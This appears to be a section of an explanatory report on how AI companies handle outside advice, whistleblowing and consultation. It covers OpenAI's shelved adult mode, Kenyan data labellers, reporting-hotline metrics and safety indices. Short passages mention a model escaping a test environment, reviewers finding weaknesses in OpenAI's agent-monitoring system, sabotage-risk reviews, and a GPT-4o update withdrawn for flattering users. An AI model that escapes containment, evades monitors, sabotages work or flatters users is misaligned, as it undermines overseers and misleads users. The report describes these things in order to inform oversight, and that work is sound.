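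Hours after the introduction, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the post surprised even OpenAI's staff.

The council discussed OpenAI's plan for an adult mode in January 2026. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says that the members unanimously opposed it, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the feature. One member feared a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI kept developing the feature. That same month, it dismissed a safety executive who had also opposed it, for what the company says were unrelated reasons.

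The warning about minors was well founded. At one point OpenAI's age-prediction system mistook about 12% of underage users for adults. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system could have let in as many as 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that the system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

In late March, OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely and said it would first study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

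The advisers got the result they wanted, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists other causes. Employees doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission, and engineers couldn't reliably stop the models from producing illegal scenarios. Investors saw little profit for the reputational risk, a concern The Next Web thinks may have been decisive. OpenAI had already postponed the feature once before the January discussion. The advisers may still have given employees and investors a respectable reason to object, and the public learned of their advice only because someone told a newspaper.

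| | Google's council | Axon's board | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Difficult questions under the AI principles | Axon's policing technology | Individual posts, plus advice on policy | Users' wellbeing |
| Information | Nothing specific promised | Early view of planned products | Basic case file; Meta can refuse more | Meetings with OpenAI's teams |
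| Publication | Google planned a report | Its own reports | Its own rulings and reports | None announced |
| Money and appointments | Google chose the members | Axon's own board | Trust financed by Meta; board selects new members | OpenAI chose the members |
| Company's duty | None announced | To consult the board, which members say Axon bypassed | To obey rulings and answer recommendations | None announced |

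### The data workers in Kenya

Most members of these bodies are academics, lawyers, doctors or former officials. Company decisions also affect people who do low-paid work on AI products, but these workers rarely become members.

In late 2021 and early 2022, workers in Nairobi labelled text for OpenAI through an outsourcing company, Sama. They read graphic descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that they took home less than $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Workers described lasting psychological harm and said they hadn't clearly understood what the job would involve. Sama said it offered counselling, and OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

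Sama employed the workers, but OpenAI decided what material it needed and what it would pay. A worker who wanted fewer disturbing passages per shift had to ask a manager at Sama, who might have had to renegotiate with OpenAI. Under OpenAI's current reporting policy, a worker in the same position would generally still have to go to the contractor first.

Data workers and content moderators in Kenya have sought more influence by organizing and by appealing to parliament. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, says the company dismissed him in 2019 for trying to form a union. Sama accused him of bullying and coercing colleagues. In May 2023, about 150 people who had worked on ChatGPT, TikTok or Facebook through contractors voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. That July, former workers on the OpenAI project asked Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions.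 Data workers in Nairobi launched a separate association in 2025.

Data labellers who work for suppliers have much less leverage than the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023. An AI company can move labelling work to another supplier or country. When Sama ended its work for OpenAI months early, people who had depended on the contract lost income or their jobs. A union at one supplier therefore can't do much unless the AI company agrees to deal with it.

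Consulting these workers could also have improved the product. Someone who reads violent passages all day knows which instructions are ambiguous and when tired workers start making mistakes, and those mistakes end up in the filter.

### OpenAI and its critics in civil society

In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring.

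One of the seven was Encode, a small advocacy group that had helped sponsor California's SB 53. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said it demanded his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for his group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and former staff about the restructuring.

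Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that its funding was unclear. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was involved, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

OpenAI could fairly ask whether a litigant was secretly paying for supposedly independent criticism. A request for funding records would mostly have answered that question, whereas private messages about a state safety bill have a much weaker connection to Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Even if OpenAI did not mean to intimidate anyone, a group with a handful of staff has to pay a lawyer and may hesitate to criticize the company again.

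OpenAI has also paid for advocacy. In late 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots and child safety, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. In January 2026 they merged the measures and presented the result as a compromise that would protect children. Other groups objected that it could shield AI companies from liability. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then put the measure on hold to negotiate with legislators, and the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition began campaigning in support.

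OpenAI pledged $10 million to the coalition and was its only funder as of April. Some child-safety organisations said they hadn't understood how closely the company was involved when the coalition asked for their endorsement, and at least two withdrew. OpenAI had publicly announced its partnership with Common Sense Media, so its interest in the subject was already known. But legislators and charities also need to know who is funding the coalition, because a legislator will give more weight to a list of children's charities than to a letter from OpenAI.

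Common Sense Media has criticised OpenAI despite working with it. In October 2026 its research arm published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which rated the product an "unacceptable risk" after testing more than 4,000 prompts. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts and self-harm on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents, but the parent accounts received no alerts. The institute did find that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as advertised.

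### Whether advice without a veto is just publicity

Critics call consultation "ethics-washing" when a company uses it mainly to look responsible. The AI researcher Meredith Whittaker used the term about Google's council. A company can get good press by announcing a panel of respected experts, then ignore their advice. If it never publishes that advice, outsiders can't tell whether the panel influences its plans. The company also benefits from the experts' reputations, which is why the Axon members' resignation was embarrassing.

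Advisers can still improve a decision they cannot block. OpenAI says members of its council helped it choose which parental controls to build first and influenced the tone of the messages it sends when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also credits outside experts with helping with a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. The company is the only source for these effects, but they are plausible, since a psychologist knows more than an engineer about how to word a message about distress, and OpenAI had little reason to resist the advice.

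As with public votes, not every panel's advice should be binding, because panel members don't answer to customers or courts if a decision turns out badly. Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can hand over binding power, but Meta did so for decisions on individual posts, where a wrong ruling does the company little harm.

Advice seems to work best when a company asks for it before its executives have committed themselves. Smith and Altman had both already announced their products, and withdrawing a product that the chief executive has announced is much harder than changing the wording of an alert.

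### Two standards for participation

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members have included Google, Meta and OpenAI, has published principles for involving the public in AI development. It says companies should treat participation as work that deserves recognition, address the difference in power between themselves and the people they consult, and involve people at every stage of development. In separate guidance on data work, it says workers should receive at least a local living wage and have clear ways to raise problems. If workers' accounts of the Nairobi project are right, the project would be hard to reconcile with that guidance.

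The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is also voluntary. It asks organisations to:

- collect and consider feedback from people outside the team that built a system, and use it in the design
- give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes
- tell affected communities about incidents and errors

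Meta's Oversight Board comes fairly close to the second item for social media posts. None of the other three bodies offers affected people an appeal. The framework also gives companies a lot of discretion, because it calls for consulting affected communities on risk assessments "as necessary" given the organisation's own risk tolerance. The tester's company could decide that it tolerates a one-in-five failure rate and so does not need to consult a hospital.

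California's SB 53 could make such provisions harder to ignore. It binds large developers to their safety frameworks, which must explain how they incorporate national standards. If the tester's company had written in its framework that it consults hospital security staff before releasing a model with dangerous hacking abilities, skipping that consultation could be a violation for her to report, at least where the risk is catastrophic.

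## Whether reporting systems and consultation work

Suppose the tester's company has 1,000 employees and its hotline received ten reports last year. Executives could take this as a sign that little is going wrong, but the count depends on two things they can't see directly:

reports = problems noticed × share of them that employees report

A hotline receives ten reports whether employees noticed 20 problems and reported half of them or noticed 100 and reported one in ten. In the second case, executives may know nothing about the other 90.

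A rise in reports is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose the second company appoints an investigator whom staff trust. The next year, staff notice only 60 problems but report 40% of them, so the hotline receives 24 reports. The company has fewer problems than before, but anyone judging by the number of reports would think problems had more than doubled.

NAVEX, which supplies Anthropic's anonymous reporting software, found that its median customer received about 1.6 reports per 100 employees in 2023. Ten reports from 1,000 people is somewhat below that median. But many hotline reports concern ordinary workplace matters, such as a manager's behaviour, so the median is a poor guide to how many AI safety reports a company should expect.

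### Measures that help separate trust from silence

A company can learn more by looking at who reports, what investigators find and what happens afterwards to the people who reported. The table shows made-up figures for two companies with 1,000 employees each. A report is "substantiated" if investigators conclude it was at least partly right.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in a year | 10 | 10 |
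| Anonymous reports | 3 | 8 |
| Substantiated reports | 5 | 1 |
| Median time to closure | 3 weeks | 4 months |
| Named reporters who left within a year | 1 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

Company B probably has the trust problem. Most of its reporters hide their names, the company rarely agrees with them, and they wait months for an answer. If 10% of its staff leave each year, the chance that both named reporters would leave through normal turnover is about 1%. At Company A, one departure among seven people is roughly what normal turnover would produce.

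Each figure could have more than one explanation, though. Employees may choose anonymity because the software makes it easy. A low substantiation rate can mean that the reports were wrong, too vague to check, or poorly investigated. A company can also close cases quickly by dismissing them. Company B can't find out whether its eight anonymous reporters suffered retaliation, because it doesn't know who they are.

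In an anonymous survey, a company can ask staff whether they saw a safety problem in the past year, whether they reported it and, if not, why. The answers help the company estimate how many problems go unreported. They also help it distinguish fear of reporting from a belief that reporting is futile, which need different remedies.

Even Company A's three-week median would be too slow for the tester, whose launch is two weeks away. A better measure for an AI company might be the share of concerns about a launch that were answered before it.

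### Evidence from corporate hotlines

The best evidence that heavy use of a hotline can be a good sign comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They obtained records of more than 1.2 million reports that employees of US public companies made through NAVEX. They then compared how heavily companies used their systems with the lawsuits and government fines they later faced, adjusting for differences between the companies.

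Companies with more reports had fewer legal problems. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting system use, roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six others, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower total settlements over three years.

Stubben and Welch didn't assign companies to receive more reports, so they can't show that the reports prevented lawsuits. Well-run companies might both encourage reports and treat people well enough to avoid being sued. The researchers could adjust for size or profitability, but they could hardly adjust for whether managers are decent. Still, their results count strongly against the view that many reports mean a bad company.

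It's less clear what they imply for AI safety. Lawsuits are a reasonable measure of harassment or fraud, but a model with weak protection against misuse may lead to no lawsuit until something terrible happens, and perhaps not even then.

In related work, Stubben and Welch also found that companies substantiated secondhand reports more often than firsthand ones. This is a reason to question SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee, which probably excludes people who hear about a problem from another team.

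### Psychological safety

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied medication errors in eight hospital nursing units. She expected better-run units to make fewer errors, but the units with better ratings for leadership and teamwork had more recorded errors. The recorded rates varied about tenfold across the units. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, observed the units and interviewed staff. In some units people talked openly about mistakes, and in others nurses expected to be blamed for them. The better-rated units probably had more recorded errors because their staff hid fewer.

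Edmondson went on to study psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take risks such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with higher psychological safety were more likely to seek help and discuss errors, and teams that did so tended to perform better. A 2017 review by Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples and also found that people shared more information where psychological safety was higher.

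Most of this research is correlational and relies on what employees say about their own teams. Success could make a team feel safe, as well as the reverse. The finding that probably transfers best to AI companies is that how safe people feel speaking up varies between teams with the same employer. A company's average could look good even if the few people who test models before launch are afraid to speak up. A company should therefore look at those teams' results separately if the groups are big enough to keep answers anonymous, which a group of five probably isn't.

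### What aviation does differently

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous clearance to descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, began to run it. The system works in four steps:

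1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report with their name on it.
2. Analysts read the report and can call the person with questions.
3. NASA removes the identifying details and returns the section with the person's name, stamped as proof that they reported.
4. NASA warns the authorities about urgent hazards and adds many of the anonymised reports to a public database.

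The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend their licence if they reported within ten days and the violation was unintentional. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. It also doesn't cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year. That is good evidence that people use the reporting system, but not that it made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. NASA warns that the numbers don't show how common a problem is. People have more reason to report an error if they could lose their licence over it, so those errors probably make up a larger share of the database than of all errors.

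AI companies could copy the independent recipient for reports and the protection for honest mistakes. Jasmine Wang says she opened an executive's email at OpenAI by accident and reported it within minutes. Under a rule like the FAA's, an accident reported that quickly wouldn't normally lead to punishment. OpenAI alleges a wider pattern of misconduct, so the rule might not have saved her job, but other staff would have known how the company would treat an accident they reported.

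A shared system could also pass warnings between companies. If a model escapes from a badly configured test environment at one company, other companies may have made the same error. A trusted body would first need to remove trade secrets from the reports, much as NASA removes names from aviation safety reports.

The tester's case fits the aviation model less well. She has made no mistake, so she needs protection from her manager rather than immunity. Her manager accepted the failure rate deliberately, and the FAA's rule excludes deliberate acts. It is also much harder to keep one of five testers anonymous than one of many thousands of pilots.

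### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed comparison of AI companies' reporting systems is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Three of these cover how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns.

The institute's own staff scored policy quality, giving 0 to 10 points on each of 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI got 1.0, and no other company exceeded 0.5. The order of the top three means very little. Averaging the items within each category and then averaging the categories reproduces the totals for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta but gives Google DeepMind about 5.8, which would put it first.

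In the system governance category, all nine companies got 0 for measuring whether their systems work, including by tracking outcomes, retaliation and reporters' satisfaction. They also got 0 for independent certification and for checking for retaliation at least 12 months after an investigation. Only Meta got any points for training.

The institute gave 0 when it found no information, so a company that measures all this privately would get the same score as one that has never considered it. AIWI's interviews suggest, for example, that at least one frontier company does offer whistleblowing training. Outsiders have almost no information, so the zeros don't show that the companies do nothing.

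Some of the scores are questionable. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its Integrity Line offers this. It got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but its deadlines don't apply to AI safety concerns.

The third indicator is closer to practice. For the Future of Life Institute, a company with a good record would have at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible retaliation case in the past 24 months. The institute lists no such survey for any of the nine companies, so the evidence for this indicator is mostly public disputes.

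Counts of public disputes have the same weakness as hotline counts. The institute found no record of whistleblower or retaliation incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. This could mean that the companies treat critics well, that nobody has dared to speak or that journalists haven't looked. Google has a long list of disputes partly because it is a huge company under close scrutiny, and some of the claims against it fail. A UK judge, for example, dismissed a sales employee's claim that Google had retaliated against her for reporting a manager.

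Parts of the index are also out of date. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six days before Devin Kim sued xAI and four months before the news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees.

### Scores for published text

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* has an even narrower basis, because the researchers read only the companies' safety frameworks. They gave each of 12 companies a percentage score for speak-up culture. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 got 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. The paper states that eight companies got 10% or less, but these five got more, so at most seven could have. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the paper, had helped G42 write its framework.

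| Company | Policy quality in the AI Safety Index (out of 10) | Speak-up culture in the framework study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 25% |
| Meta | 4.7 | 10% or less |
| xAI | 1.0 | 75% |

The two sets of scores differ so much because they cover different documents. OpenAI scored poorly in the framework study because its promise to protect people from retaliation is in its separate Raising Concerns Policy, not its framework. xAI scored well because its framework promises whistleblower protection, including for people who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, though xAI has published no full policy explaining how this works.

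Neither score measures what happens to an employee who speaks up. The framework that earned xAI its 75% was about a month old when the company allegedly dismissed Kim over his safety warnings. If his account is true, the promise did not protect him. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that companies may not do what they have written. It cites xAI's release of its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation that the company had committed to publish.

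The expert panel considered the scores for Meta's policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Meta told the institute it was also developing a process for reporting AI risks, including breaches of its safety framework. Employees could use it anonymously, but every report would ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A tester might hesitate to report a problem with a model if one of them had approved its launch.

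The scores can still be useful as warnings. OpenAI got 0 in the index for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind got 10. A few months later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak. He says it was over his contacts with METR, though the company hasn't publicly connected his dismissal to them. Whatever the reason, a reader of the index could have seen that this kind of contact was risky.

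Companies' descriptions of their own protections also need checking. In a late 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies protect employees who go to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "Full", the strongest protection listed, but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

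### What insiders and reviewers have disclosed

Interviews with insiders give more direct evidence of how reporting systems work in practice. One person told AIWI that using an official channel would probably lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A count of dismissed whistleblowers would leave out this kind of retaliation.

People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation are probably more distrustful than their colleagues, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. They do show that some people at frontier companies distrust the reporting channels, which the policies alone couldn't reveal.

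Anthropic seems to have disclosed the most about how its reporting channel works in practice. According to AIWI, Anthropic has informally given METR information about how much staff used the channel. But no figures appear to be public, and AIWI wants the company to publish such information regularly.

One small piece of evidence about access comes from 2024, when an Anthropic employee tried to file a report and couldn't remember the internal link. The employee found it with a search and then added a few more obvious shortcuts to the page. That is encouraging, but a frightened employee might find the search harder than someone testing the system out of curiosity.

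### What the EU asks of companies

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to treating speak-up culture as something companies should measure. Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign the safety chapter promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples of what this looks like include:

- leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff
- staff who can challenge decisions about serious risks and have enough independence to assess them fairly
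- anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so
- reporting channels that people actively use, with an appropriate response to what they report
- a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy, which staff can easily find

In the fourth example, active use is a good sign, which fits the hotline research well. A company that boasted of having received no reports would need to explain why there were none.

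The main weakness of the Code's list is that its items are only examples, so a company could probably comply without meeting every one, including the provision against retaliation. The Future of Life Institute notes that publishing the whistleblower policy on a website is one way to make it readily available. Google and xAI have both signed the relevant chapter, but neither had a full public policy by June 2026.

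The Code also doesn't require companies to publish their survey results, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers. It could ask a signatory for its latest survey results, broken down by team, and for the number of reports. Even if the answers stayed confidential, a company without this data would find it hard to explain why.

### How outside reviewers can get honest answers

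An outside reviewer can look for problems that staff never reported. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines reviews in which an independent organisation checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. It cites research from other industries in which employees told auditors about problems they had kept from senior management.

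Employees may also censor themselves because they are afraid, think speaking up is futile, or worry that talking to a reviewer will breach a confidentiality agreement. A shared reward can make the problem worse. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups behaved dishonestly when everyone would benefit, and suggest that a successful launch or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect. If the tester's whole team owns shares that will rise after the launch, its members will probably tell a reviewer who interviews them together that the safeguards are adequate, even if they have doubts.

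They recommend several remedies:

- anonymous surveys, and private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous
- strong protection for people who report a breach
- a clear explanation of what staff may and should tell the reviewer, whatever their confidentiality agreements say
- bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches

The third remedy would be cheap and could matter most at OpenAI, given the dispute over what Korbak was allowed to tell METR. The fourth could backfire, because if a team loses its bonus when a reviewer finds a breach, everyone on the team has another reason to keep quiet. A company could reduce this risk by rewarding people who disclose breaches early.

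A reviewer can also make individual answers harder to trace. If the reviewer interviews only the tester, her manager will know who mentioned the one-in-five figure. If the reviewer interviews everyone on the team and asks each of them for the latest test results, the tester can answer a routine question instead of volunteering an accusation.

The type of review matters too. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads documents such as policies and organisation charts, and the company then announces the review. This would add little to the scores for published text. Their more ambitious version includes staff interviews and an evaluation firm with expertise in frontier AI. Any reviewer who wants the company's business again has a reason to be lenient, and even an honest one would check only whether the company followed its framework. The tester's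 company could pass because its framework never set a maximum failure rate.

Outside reviewers now do substantial work at the leading companies. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In October it also described a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from the research group Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. Reviewers who find weaknesses themselves depend less on what staff are willing to admit.

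Reviews that rely on the company's answers are less reliable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. The reviewers had to take many of the company's statements on trust and warned that their methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game the review. An employee who could contact the reviewers privately would be a useful check on such statements. None of the remedies for self-censorship appears to have been tested at an AI company, so the case for them rests on experience in other industries.

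### Whether consultation changed a model or a launch

Public consultation has changed the instructions companies give their models, as with the disability principle in Claude 3's constitution and some of OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec. In both cases, outsiders can trace a written rule back to members of the public.

It's harder to show that the models then behaved differently. Anthropic would have had to train two versions of Claude 3, with and without the new principle, and compare their answers to questions about disability, much as it did with the research models in its 2023 experiment.

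No public consultation appears to have stopped, delayed or changed the launch of a model. In the closest case, OpenAI shelved adult mode after its council of wellbeing experts objected, but investors and staff had objected too. Companies have hardly ever asked the public about launches, so the lack of examples isn't strong evidence that the public has nothing useful to say about them.

Users have had more obvious influence by complaining. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. These users had leverage that survey participants lack because they could cancel their subscriptions. But popular demand isn't always a good guide to safety. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April because it made the model too flattering.

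Specialists who find a specific fault can also get quick results. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT's agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company could reproduce the flaws and had a clear interest in fixing them. Public consultation, by contrast, mostly produces preferences, which a company can weigh against its other aims and set aside without anyone being able to prove it wrong.

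A company could test whether consultation affects its launches by writing down its plan, including the release date and safeguards, before asking anyone for advice. It could then publish the plan, the advice and the final decision together. If the plan never changed over ten launches, readers could tell from the published advice whether the company was already doing what people wanted or wasn't listening.
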